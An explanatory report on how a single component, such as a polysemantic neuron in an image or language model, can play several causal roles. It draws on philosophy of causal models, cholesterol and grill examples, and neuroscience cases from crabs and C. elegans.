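# How one component can play several causal roles in a mechanistic explanation of a neural network

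## What are components, variables and features?

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes how the network's parts act on one another to produce something the network does, such as labelling a photograph or continuing a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for such explanations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the obvious parts of a network often don't correspond to any recognisable function. A single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so that an explanation has to mention it in several places. Whether that neuron has several causal roles, or one role that people describe in several ways, depends on whether one is counting components, variables or features, which are easy to confuse but give different counts.

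### Mechanisms

Philosophers of science developed the current notion of a mechanism largely from cases in biology. On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon is a collection of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the role of organisation with a mantle clock. The phenomenon is the steady turning of the hands. The parts are a spring and some wheels, their activities are unwinding and turning, and their organisation is which wheel meshes with which, and when. Swapping two wheels would probably stop the clock, whereas swapping two grains in a sandpile would not change the pile's mass.

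The phenomenon being explained determines what belongs to the mechanism. A clock's varnish is part of the clock, but it doesn't help explain why the hands turn. The definition also doesn't limit a part to one activity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly allows the same entity to do different things at several stages of a process.

A mechanistic explanation picks out causal relations, which show where one could intervene to change the network's behaviour. A complete description of the network is not enough. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function and still have no idea why it behaves as it does in a particular context.

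### Variables, causal models and interventions

A variable is a set of mutually exclusive alternative states, one of which holds on any occasion. A causal model is a set of variables with a function for each that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. Variables whose causes lie outside the model simply receive their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example, and three of its variables are enough here:

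- *G*, the gas level: 0 (off), 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high)
- *I*, the igniter: 1 if someone presses it, 0 if not
- *F*, the flame: 0 (off), 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high)

The model has one equation, *F* = *G* × *I*. With the gas on high, the flame is 3 × 1 = 3 if the igniter is pressed and 3 × 0 = 0 if it is not.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. Formally, one replaces the equation for that variable with the chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. If the gas is off and nobody has touched the igniter, someone can still pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. This sets *F* to 2, but *G* and *I* stay at 0. Setting *G* to 2 while *I* is 1, by contrast, does produce a flame. This asymmetry makes the equation causal, since an ordinary algebraic equation can be read in either direction.

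McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* counts *X* as a direct cause of *Y* if there is at least one way of holding all the other variables fixed under which some change to *X* changes *Y*. For example, the gas level makes no difference to the flame while the igniter is at 0, so someone who tested only in that condition would wrongly conclude that the gas level is not a direct cause of the flame.

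A variable's causal role in a model consists of what it depends on and what depends on it. In the three-variable model, the flame depends on the gas level, which depends on no other variable. If we add a variable for the knob, the gas level depends on the knob, so it has a different role in the larger model even though the grill is the same.

A component is a physical or architectural part of a system. The grill model has two components, a burner and an igniter, but three variables, because the gas level and the flame are both states of the burner. The burner itself is not a variable, since it doesn't take a value. It has variables, as a person has a height and a temperature. The grill's legs are also components, though they contribute nothing to this model, and the weight of the whole grill is a variable that doesn't belong to any single component.

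In McDonald's formal account of what a model means, an interpretation lists one object for each variable, in order, and assigns each value a property that the object might have. The same object may appear more than once. For the grill, with the variables ordered *G*, *I*, *F*, the list is (burner, igniter, burner).

A variable must have exactly one value at a time, so its values must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. For example, a door is either open or closed. If two states can hold at once, we must either assign them to different variables or redefine the values as combinations, such as "both" or "only the first". There are also rules about which variables can appear together in one model, but these are harder to state.

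### Units, layers and attention heads

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its components are parts of that arrangement rather than physical parts, since the same network can run on different chips. The smallest component that matters here is the unit, which most researchers call a neuron. In the simplest common design, a unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight set during training, adds up the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The number it passes on is its activation. A unit with weights 2 and −4 that receives 3 and 1 has an activation of 6 − 4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 1, the total is −2 and the activation is 0.

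A layer's activations form a list of numbers that defines a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Each unit is an axis of this space, and a fixed proportion of activity across several units is a direction between the axes.

Networks that process images apply the same weights at every position in the image. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article on what units in an image classifier respond to, therefore distinguishes a neuron at one position from a channel, which is the same detector applied at every position. People who talk about "the" neuron for something usually mean the channel. A channel's activation at one position in one image is a single number.

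Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). They contain attention heads as well as units. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on an earlier name, most of the information it brings to the current position comes from that name. A head outputs a list of numbers, each of which is a variable, so one head has many variables even before anyone interprets them.

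A network is far easier to intervene on than a grill, because a researcher can stop the calculation after some layer, overwrite a number and let the rest run.

### Features: vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" to describe how an activation relates to the network's input, such as a photograph or a sentence, but they have used it in two senses. In *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reading algorithms off the weights of an image classifier, a feature is a number inside the network, computed from the input. It corresponds to a direction in a layer and often to a single neuron. Elsewhere, a feature is something in the input, such as a curve or a positive tone.

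Williams and colleagues separate the two senses using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. A representation's vehicle is the internal state that does the encoding, and its content is what that state stands for. Vehicles have causes and effects inside the network, and knowing their content helps us make sense of those causes and effects. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network encodes and uses, and its vehicle is the internal state that encodes it.

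Vehicle and content match neatly in the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe. An early layer of InceptionV1, a classifier trained on photographs, has a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The vehicle is one unit's activation, and the content is a curve at that unit's orientation. Units in later layers that respond to circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors.

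The words "and uses" in the definition limit features to properties that the network's calculation depends on. Millière and Buckner ask their readers to imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use that information. Similarly, a researcher may be able to decode some property of a sentence from a layer's activations even though no later step in the calculation depends on it. Such a property is not a feature.

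### The neuron for cats and cars

A network need not give each feature its own unit, and the connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled the mind with networks of simple elements, saw advantages in sharing units between features. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local schemes, which use one element per entity, with distributed schemes, in which each entity is a pattern over many elements and each element belongs to the patterns of many entities. This overlap lets a network generalise. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes also affect its output for gorillas, because the two animals' patterns share elements. But the network has trouble representing "chimpanzee" and "onion" at once if they are alternative patterns over the same set of elements. The paper's remedy is to use separate groups of elements for the one who likes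 and the thing liked.

Hinton and his co-authors could choose what the patterns in their networks represented, but when a network has learned its own weights, researchers have to find out what its patterns represent. They may find that a single unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 in the layer "mixed4e" of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* reported in 2017 that it responds to cats, foxes and cars, and Olah and colleagues described it in 2020 as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They call such a neuron polysemantic. In this report, a polysemantic unit is one that takes part in encoding two or more unrelated features.

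Olah and colleagues think the unit responds to cats and cars separately, not to something they share, such as roundness or shine. Their evidence comes from generated images. Starting from random noise, a program adjusts an image step by step to raise the unit's activation. To get several different images, it also penalises them for resembling one another. The results contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than a blend. This is decent evidence. The penalty can introduce artefacts, as *Feature Visualization* notes, but the article also shows photographs that activate the unit.

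However, a unit that responds to varied inputs is not necessarily polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a unit that responds to dogs' heads whether they face left or right, and nobody thinks it encodes two unrelated things. Calling the cat-and-car unit polysemantic therefore depends on judging that its triggers are unrelated. The images also show only what activates the unit, not how later layers use its activation.

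Such units occur in language models as well as in older image classifiers. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sorts the activations of a language model's neuron into clusters by meaning and refines an explanation for each cluster. The paper reports that these explanations track the neuron's activation markedly better than explanations written in a single pass. Neurons with several meanings make it hard to explain a network connection by connection. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections, and nobody can consider them one at a time.

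A made-up example shows how many variables the cat-and-car unit might carry. Let *cat* be 1 if the photograph shows a cat's face and 0 if not, and let *car* be 1 if it shows the front of a car and 0 if not. Unit A has the activation 2 × *cat* + 2 × *car*. Unit B, in the same layer, has the activation 2 × *cat* + *car*.

| Photograph | *cat* | *car* | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
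| cat only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| car only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Unit A's activation is 2 for both a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a car, so a model with no other variable from that layer cannot explain why the network labels one "cat" and the other "car". This counts against treating the activation as the unit's only variable, even though it is all that later layers receive from the unit and all that an intervention on the unit sets.

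The unit could also be described as having two variables, one for cats and one for cars, just as the burner has a gas level and a flame. Cats and cars can appear in the same photograph, which suggests two variables (or one with four combined values). However, a person can measure the gas and the flame separately, whereas an activation of 2 in unit A does not show which of the two supposed variables has the value 1.

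A third answer is that units A and B jointly carry two variables, so A has a share in both. In every row of the table, A minus B equals *car*, and B minus half of A equals *cat*. Both are weighted sums, which is what a unit in the next layer computes, so the next layer can separate the two features exactly even though unit A alone mixes them. (Real networks appear to encode more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition, and then the separation is only approximate.) Unit A is therefore part of the vehicle of both features. In the photograph with only a cat, both activations are 2. Overwriting A with 4 raises the next layer's value for *car* from 0 to 2 and lowers its value for *cat* from 1 to 0.

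## Can one part supply several variables to a causal model?

One part can supply several variables, as the grill's burner did with its gas level and its flame. Philosophers who work with causal models accept a few conditions on which variables may appear together, and none of these limits how many may come from one object. But the conditions do exclude some pairs, including some that naturally come to mind when a unit seems to have two jobs.

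### Conditions on a set of variables

McDonald lists three conditions that everyone in the field accepts, at least in outline. Exclusivity and exhaustivity require a variable's values to be mutually exclusive and to cover every case. Distinctness requires the states that different variables represent to be logically and conceptually independent of each other.

The requirement that variables be distinct excludes pairs such as a room's temperature in Celsius and its temperature in Fahrenheit. If a model included both, an intervention could set the first to 0 and the second to 100, but no room can have both temperatures. The model would also contain a dependence that isn't causal. If the Celsius figure had been lower, the Fahrenheit figure would have been lower too, but only because both figures describe the same temperature.

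Two states are distinct exactly when they can occur together, and McDonald points out that this depends on what the modeller allows to vary. For example, suppose a railway line splits into two tracks that lead to the same station. If the modeller allows only one train, "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" exclude each other, but if the modeller allows a second train, both tracks can be occupied at once and the two states are distinct.

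McDonald calls such a background assumption a modal profile, and it affects what counts as a cause in the model. Suppose someone pulls a lever that sends the train down the right-hand track. Pulling the lever is not a cause of the train's arrival if the number of trains is fixed, but it is a cause if the number can vary. Most people would deny that it is a cause, because the train arrives whether or not anyone pulls the lever.

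McDonald also mentions another candidate condition, independent fixability, which the philosopher James Woodward and others have defended. It requires that every combination of values of the variables in a model be possible. McDonald thinks that this follows from distinctness, at least at first sight, if both conditions use the same sense of "possible". But if distinctness applies only to pairs of variables, independent fixability is the stronger condition. Suppose a model has a variable for each of two light switches and a third for whether exactly one of them is on. Any two of these variables can have any combination of values, so they satisfy pairwise distinctness. But the three together violate independent fixability, because if both switches are on, the third variable can't have the value "exactly one is on".

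None of this mentions the number of objects. On McDonald's working assumption, a variable's value represents an object's having a certain property over a certain period. Changing the property or the period is enough to give a different state, even if the object is the same. (A separate requirement, modularity, concerns whether someone can change one causal relation in a model and leave the others as they are.)

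### Four ways to get several variables from one part

A part can have several roles without supplying several variables to a causal model. Saying that it has several roles might mean that several of its properties matter, that one property matters on several occasions, that different ranges of one property have different effects, or that the part contributes to several quantities that belong to a larger group.

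Different properties of one part, such as a ladder's opacity and conductivity, usually supply different variables. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, discusses someone who holds an aluminium ladder against a power line. The ladder's conductivity explains the electrocution and its opacity seems irrelevant. But the physical states that make the ladder opaque overlap with those that make it conduct, so opacity also counts as a cause on a simple counterfactual test. Kroedel finds problems with the conditions that would rule it out as a cause, and proposes a criterion on which opacity lacks explanatory relevance even if it is a cause.

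Under independent fixability, the ladder's opacity and conductivity count as two variables only if it could have been made of another material. In that case, all four combinations of the properties are possible. For example, painted wood is opaque and doesn't conduct, while the coating on a touch screen is transparent and conducts. If the ladder has to be bare aluminium, neither property can vary, so neither is a variable.

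The same property at different times also gives several variables. For example, a unit's activations at the third and seventh tokens of a sentence are two numbers, and a researcher can overwrite either while holding the other fixed.

Suppose that a unit's effect depends on context, so that its activation makes one word more likely in French text and an unrelated word more likely in English text. A causal model can represent this with one variable for the activation and another for the language, where the effect of the first depends on the second. The grill model already works like this, since the gas level affects the flame only if someone presses the igniter. Separate variables for "activation in French" and "activation in English" would violate exhaustivity, because the second would have no value for a text entirely in French.

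*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) gives an example from ecology. Two habitats may have the same biodiversity but different stability because their species interact differently. Ecologists can still treat biodiversity as a single variable that causes stability if they hold the context fixed by comparing habitats with similar interactions.

Different ranges of one property don't give independent variables either. A thermostat might turn on the heating below 18 degrees and the cooling above 25. If "cold" and "hot" are separate yes-or-no variables, only three of the four combinations are possible, because the temperature can't be both. A single variable with the values cold, mild and hot covers those three cases and has two effects, each in its own range. Similarly, a unit that does one thing when its activation is weak and another when it is strong supplies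 one variable with two effects.

The last case, a share in several joint quantities, is the one that best fits units A and B in the example of cats and cars. A bulldozer steers by running its two tracks at different speeds. Let its forward speed be the average of the two, and let its turn be the right track's speed minus the left's:

| Left track | Right track | Forward speed | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
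| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The turn changes between the first two rows while the forward speed stays the same, and the forward speed changes between the first and last rows while the turn stays the same. Because the tracks can also run backwards, the driver can produce any combination of forward speed and turn within the limits of the engine. Forward speed and turn therefore satisfy independent fixability, and so do the speeds of the two tracks. A model with all four variables violates it, because any two of them determine the other two.

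The left track contributes to both joint quantities, but neither is a property of that track alone. If the driver changes only the left track's speed from 2 to 4 in the first row, the forward speed rises to 4 and the turn falls to 0. In McDonald's list of the objects that a model's variables describe, the entry for both quantities would be the pair of tracks. The pair is a composite, and Blanchard (2023) concludes in *The causal efficacy of composites* that explaining how composites can be causes is an open and difficult problem for interventionism.

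Both pairs of variables pass, so the conditions don't tell us which to use. For a layer of units, the same freedom includes rotating the axes along which we measure its activations. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for making them. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that Woodward's 2003 account lacks effective constraints on variables, and so either fails to prefer high-level explanations where they seem best or favors explanations at too high a level. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* recommends choosing on practical grounds, such as which measurements and modelling techniques are available. On such grounds, a driver would probably choose forward speed and turn, and a mechanic working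 on a broken track would probably choose the track speeds.

### How much can one number carry?

Suppose a unit's activation is *h* = *a* × *f*₁ + *b* × *f*₂, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the strengths of two features and neither weight is zero. Setting *h* to a value *c* leaves one equation with two unknowns:

*f*₂ = (*c* − *a* × *f*₁) / *b*

For a given *h*, every choice of *f*₁ has a matching *f*₂. If both weights are 2 and *h* is 4, the strengths could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 0.5 and 1.5. The activation could serve as both variables only if each value of *h* corresponded to exactly one value of each feature, but here it corresponds to a line of combinations. A later component that receives only *h* will respond the same way to all of them. So one weighted sum can't serve as two continuous variables that can be set independently.

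A second unit removes the ambiguity, because two equations in two unknowns have one solution unless one unit's weights are a multiple of the other's. The next layer could therefore recover *cat* and *car* exactly from units A and B together.

The limit is less strict for features that are either present or absent. Unit A had the same activation for a cat as for a car, but unit B's activation, 2 × *cat* + *car*, is different for each combination of the two features. A cat is present if B is 2 or 3, and a car is present if B is 1 or 3. These two variables satisfy every condition above, and a researcher can set any combination of them by overwriting B's activation.

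Using these variables is difficult. As B increases from 0 to 3, *car* goes up, down and up again, and no weighted sum of B alone can follow that pattern. The network would need several units with different thresholds and a further step to combine their activations. One could also interleave the digits of two numbers, so that 12 and 34 become 1324, but recovering them would take even more computation. A single number can therefore carry several variables in principle, but whether it does so in a given network depends on whether later layers can separate them.

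### The cholesterol case

When a variable combines several others, it may be unclear what an intervention on it would do. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with total cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their hypothetical example, researchers who don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol find that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower it. But low-density lipoprotein (LDL) causes heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) prevents it, so two diets that lower the total by the same amount can affect the heart differently.

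Some invented numbers make the problem easy to see. Let a patient's percentage risk of heart disease be 10 + 0.2 × LDL − 0.2 × HDL, in arbitrary units of cholesterol:

| Change | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| LDL rises by 20 | 120 | 50 | 170 | 24% |
| HDL rises by 20 | 100 | 70 | 170 | 16% |
| each rises by 10 | 110 | 60 | 170 | 20% |

The total rises from 150 to 170 in all three cases, but the risk can go up, go down or stay the same. So the question of what would happen to the risk if the total rose to 170 has no single answer. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

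In their own version, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is low, medium or high. A low total means that both kinds are low, and a high total means that both are high. Only a medium total is ambiguous, because either kind could be the high one. With a medium total, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is high and 0.1 if HDL is high, compared with about 0.48 in the population as a whole.

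Spirtes and Scheines add that a randomised trial would not expose the problem. If a drug brought everyone to a medium total by one route, its trial would produce a clear result, and nothing in the data would show that another drug might have the opposite effect.

Controlling for more variables doesn't help either. As Dong explains, the misleading association doesn't come from another factor that affects both total cholesterol and the heart. If researchers hold HDL fixed while they change the total, they are changing LDL. The remedy is to replace the total with HDL and LDL. Dong allows exceptions, because coarse variables are often easier to measure and reveal broader patterns, which may justify a modest amount of ambiguity.

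Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute about body mass index. Some argue that studies of obesity and mortality don't support causal conclusions, because different ways of reaching the same index may affect mortality differently. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* accepts that the index is a coarse proxy, and that obesity is ideally a list of many factors. But it denies that the difficulty of measuring those factors bears on whether they have a well-defined effect.

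Overwriting a polysemantic unit has an unambiguous effect on later layers because they receive only one number from it. Setting unit A to 4 affects them in the same way whatever the 4 stands for. Changing total cholesterol is different because the body reacts separately to LDL and HDL. Describing the intervention on the unit as, for instance, "adding a car" is still ambiguous.

A sum over several units is the closer counterpart of total cholesterol. In the photograph with only a cat, units A and B both had an activation of 2. Suppose a researcher raises their sum from 4 to 6. If the researcher does this by raising A, the next layer's value for *cat* (B minus half of A) falls from 1 to 0, as before. If the researcher raises B instead, the value rises to 3.

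### Detecting a mixed variable

Researchers who don't know that a variable is a mixture may also get the direction of causation wrong. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) starts from the cholesterol example, in which HDL also causes one disease and LDL causes another. Suppose researchers measure total cholesterol and both diseases, but not HDL or LDL separately.

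The two diseases are statistically unrelated in the population because HDL and LDL vary independently, but the diseases are related among people with the same total cholesterol. A patient without disease 1 probably has little HDL, so more of the total must be LDL, which makes disease 2 more likely. Standard causal discovery algorithms treat this pattern as a sign that two independent causes share an effect, so they would output a model in which the two diseases cause the patient's cholesterol level.

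The remedy that Casini and colleagues propose is to look for independent sources of variation, which they call shocks. HDL, LDL and each disease have a shock of their own. The total has none, since its parts determine it completely. This gives the following pattern:

| Measured variable | HDL's shock | LDL's shock | Disease 1's shock | Disease 2's shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol | yes | yes | no | no |
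| Disease 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Disease 2 | no | yes | no | yes |

Every shock that reaches the total also reaches one of the diseases. If the total were an ordinary effect of the two diseases, it would have a shock of its own. Casini and colleagues show that the absence of such a shock, together with the statistical pattern above, is enough to identify the total as an ill-defined variable with two underlying parts. To find out which shocks reach which variables, they suggest independent component analysis, a family of statistical methods that separate mixed signals into independent sources. These methods require shocks that are not normally distributed.

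The test also depends on which variables the researchers measure. Suppose they record, instead of disease 2, each patient's dairy intake, which raises LDL. LDL's own shock then reaches the total but neither of the other measured variables, so it looks like the total's own shock, and the method can only narrow down the possibilities. The method also relies on simplifying assumptions, for example that there are no causal loops, that shocks add to a variable's other causes, and that effects along different routes don't cancel exactly.

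Whether a variable is well-defined can depend on which other variables are in the model. In a model that contains only dairy food and total cholesterol, total cholesterol is well-defined, because eating more dairy food raises it by a single route. It becomes ill-defined when the model also includes something that the two parts of total cholesterol affect differently.

### Many parts, one role

Philosophers have paid more attention to the reverse case, multiple realisability, in which many different parts or states serve a single role. *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* (Ross, 2020) traces the idea to Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor. Shells, banknotes and cheques, for example, can all be money, although they have little in common physically. Putnam and Fodor concluded that explaining such cases by their physical details would miss the pattern they share.

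Elliott Sober disagreed, using the example of smoking and lung cancer. Different cigarettes may contain different carcinogens, but in his view the carcinogens cause the cancer, and naming them never makes an explanation worse, even if it gives more detail than the listener wanted. Ross replies that Sober considers one person's cancer, whereas Putnam and Fodor were concerned with a type of event. To explain why smokers in general get cancer, it matters how many cases a factor controls. Removing one carcinogen would help only smokers whose cigarettes contain it, while stopping smoking would help them all.

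A network can have both arrangements at once, as with units A and B, which both contribute to *cat* and to *car*.

The same level of total cholesterol can have a definite effect on one disease but not on another. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines change the probabilities so that a medium total gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Total cholesterol is then a perfectly good cause of heart disease, because both ways of reaching a medium total have the same effect on it. But the probability of disease 1 is still 0.9 if HDL is the high one and 0.2 if it is not, so a medium total has no definite effect on disease 1.

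## How do interaction-based accounts assign roles to a part?

A causal model lists the objects its variables describe, but the modeller has to choose those objects. One tradition in the philosophy of science starts from this choice, identifying a system's parts, and what each does, by how they act on one another to produce a phenomenon.

Philosophers usually call these accounts mechanistic, or "the new mechanism", rather than interactive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discusses mechanistic accounts alongside interventionist accounts and the kairetic account, which includes only the factors that make a difference in an explanation. The encyclopedia's entry on mechanisms uses "interactive" for mechanisms whose activities have complex timing, not for a school of thought.

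The mechanistic and interventionist camps also overlap. *Interventionist Omissions* (2022) notes that many prominent new mechanists endorse interventionism, but uses a classic model of gene regulation in bacteria to argue that some mechanistic explanations don't fit interventionism well. Siegel and Craver call it a temptation to set the two theories against each other.

### Parts, activities and operations

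In 1996 the philosopher Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts, according to direct causal laws. He later replaced the laws with generalisations about how a change in one part would change another. He also required that one could, in principle, remove a part from the mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. A part that meets this requirement has an identity independent of its role, so it could have a role in two mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the requirement is too strong for some biochemical mechanisms, whose parts may be short-lived.

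In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism differently, as entities and activities that together produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition. Activities are ways of producing change, such as pulling or firing. Rabiza explains in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) that, on this view, an entity's function is the role it plays through its activities.

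This suggests that we could count a part's roles by counting its activities, but it is not clear how to count activities. A neuron that makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical might be engaging in one activity or two. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, complains that defenders of activities give no general account of what an activity is and leave it to scientists to list them.

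In their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe decomposition and localisation, two strategies scientists use to discover mechanisms. Decomposition breaks a phenomenon into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part of the system.

A simple electric rice cooker uses two parts to perform three operations. It heats the rice, detects when the water has boiled away, and switches itself off. A hot plate does the heating, and a magnet does the other two. The magnet holds the switch closed until the pot gets hotter than boiling water, when it loses its magnetism and releases the switch. One operation can also be spread over many parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that scientists sometimes have to give up on localising operations in particular parts altogether.

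### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, whose work influenced the new mechanists, proposed dividing a system into parts so that interactions within each part are stronger than interactions between parts. A system that can be divided this way is nearly decomposable. Simon illustrated the advantage of such systems with two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds stable subassemblies and loses only a little work at each interruption, while the other has to start the whole watch again. Simon thought that evolution favours nearly decomposable systems for a similar reason.

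An invented example shows how this criterion applies when two groups share an element. Suppose P and Q interact with a strength of 9, as do S and T. R interacts with each of these four with a strength of 4, and every other pair interacts with a strength of 1.

| Division into parts | Average strength within parts | Average strength between parts |
|---|---|---|
| PQ and ST, ignoring R | 9 | 1 |
| PQR and ST | 6.5 | 2 |
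| PQ and RST | 6.5 | 2 |
| PQ, R and ST | 9 | 2.5 |

Without R, the system divides neatly in two. R fits equally well into either half, so the criterion doesn't determine which half it belongs to. Treating R as a separate part avoids the tie, and R then interacts substantially with both of the other parts. A shared part makes a system less decomposable, but not impossible to divide.

### One part in several mechanisms

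When a heart valve closes, it stops blood from flowing back and starts the vibrations that a doctor hears as a thump through a stethoscope. The valve therefore plays one role in explaining why blood flows in one direction and another in explaining the sound.

The phenomenon being explained determines which parts belong to a mechanism, and a part's role is its contribution to that phenomenon. The same part can contribute to two phenomena, so it can belong to two mechanisms and have a role in each. We therefore have to specify the phenomenon before we can ask what a part's role is.

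Once we have chosen a phenomenon, experiments can show whether the valve contributes to it, so the valve's role isn't a matter of opinion. But Franklin-Hall points out that we have to choose the phenomenon, since nothing in the world determines which behaviour we should explain.

It also becomes very easy to assign a part several roles if any two phenomena count. "Blood flows on Mondays" and "blood flows on Tuesdays" describe different phenomena, but nobody would give the valve a separate role in each. The claim that a part has two roles is more informative if the two phenomena can occur separately and the part demonstrably helps produce both. Biologists have shown this for individual neurons.

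### Crab neurons that switch rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small group of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. It produces a slow gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth inside the stomach, and a faster pyloric rhythm, which helps to filter the food. Researchers found that many of the neurons switch between the two rhythms. They had previously thought that separate, only weakly coupled groups of neurons generated the rhythms, which would have made the ganglion a good example of near-decomposability.

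A neuron can fire in time with a rhythm without helping to generate it. Weimann and Marder (1994) tested whether the switching neurons help to generate the rhythms by disturbing the activity of two of them while the rhythms were running (*Switching Neurons Are Integral Members of Multiple Oscillatory Networks*). They were the ventricular dilator neuron, usually classed as pyloric, and the lateral gastric neuron, usually classed as gastric.

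Researchers disturbed a neuron and checked whether this reset the rhythm. Suppose a rhythm has a beat every second, and someone disturbs a neuron shortly after the beat at 2 seconds. If the neuron only follows the rhythm, the next beats still come at 3, 4 and 5 seconds. If it helps to generate the rhythm, they may come at 3.4, 4.4 and 5.4 seconds instead.

Both neurons could fire in time with the pyloric rhythm when there was no gastric rhythm, and in time with the gastric rhythm when gastric activity was strong. In each case, disturbing the neurons could reset the rhythm they were following. Weimann and Marder concluded that the neurons belong to the circuits that generate both rhythms.

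A causal model can treat these neurons like the unit whose effect depended on the language of the text, except that their effect depends on the state of the ganglion.

However, *Central Pattern Generating Neurons Simultaneously* describes many neurons that express both rhythms at once, such as gastric neurons whose firing shows a pyloric pattern during the active phase of the gastric cycle. This is weaker evidence of two roles than the resetting experiments provide, because a neuron can express a rhythm without helping to generate it.

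### A worm neuron with several outputs

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers know how they connect. Two of them, a left and right pair called HSN, sit near the muscles that push out eggs and send branches to the head. *A single neuron in C. elegans orchestrates multiple motor outputs* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) investigates HSN's effects on egg-laying and movement.

They first bred worms in which blue light activates only the HSN neuron. The light immediately made the worms lay eggs and move faster. It had neither effect in mutants without HSN, which confirms that it acted through that neuron. In worms that were already moving fast, the burst of speed was followed by several minutes of slower movement.

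Neither the speeding up nor the later slowing depends on laying an egg. Huang and colleagues treated some worms with a drug that left them without eggs, and activating HSN still made these worms speed up, though slightly less, and later slow down. If laying eggs had caused the worms to speed up, HSN would have only one immediate effect.

The next step was to find out which chemical signals produce each effect, mainly by disabling genes:

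| Effect of activating HSN | Timing | Signals involved | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg-laying | immediate | serotonin and the neuropeptide NLP-3 | less egg-laying in worms without either signal |
| Faster movement | immediate | other neuropeptides, including FLP-2 and FLP-28 | still present without serotonin and NLP-3, but absent when HSN can't process neuropeptides |
| Slower movement | lasts for minutes | serotonin | weaker in worms that can't make serotonin |

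Worms without FLP-2 and FLP-28 still laid eggs, but sped up much less than usual. Researchers can also disrupt egg-laying while leaving the increase in speed in place. Together, these results are good evidence for two separate routes, although some of the genetic changes also affected other neurons. For example, the deletion that prevented HSN from processing neuropeptides also occurred in about five other types of neuron.

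The signals don't match the roles one to one. Serotonin contributes to both egg-laying and the later slowing. The slowing depends partly on a second neuron, NSM, which takes up HSN's serotonin and releases it again. Egg-laying depends on more than one signal. Brewer, Olson and colleagues (2019), in *Serotonin and neuropeptides are both released by the HSN command neuron*, found that worms without serotonin had far milder problems with egg-laying than worms without HSN.

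The list of HSN's roles may not be complete either. *The HSN egg-laying command neurons regulate the defecation motor program* (Ravi, Garcia and Collins, 2019) adds a role in defecation, and the wiring diagram shows connections between HSN and the motor neurons that control defecation.

HSN supplies several variables to a causal model because the amounts of serotonin and FLP-2 it releases are different quantities. One could also divide HSN itself, since Huang and colleagues attribute egg-laying and speeding to different branches of the neuron as well as to different signals. We can describe HSN as one part with two roles or as two branches with one role each, and both descriptions fit the experiments.

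### Applying the approach to neural networks

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Their main example is Olah and colleagues' work on curve detectors in InceptionV1, which Kästner and Crook describe in terms of decomposition, localisation and recomposition.

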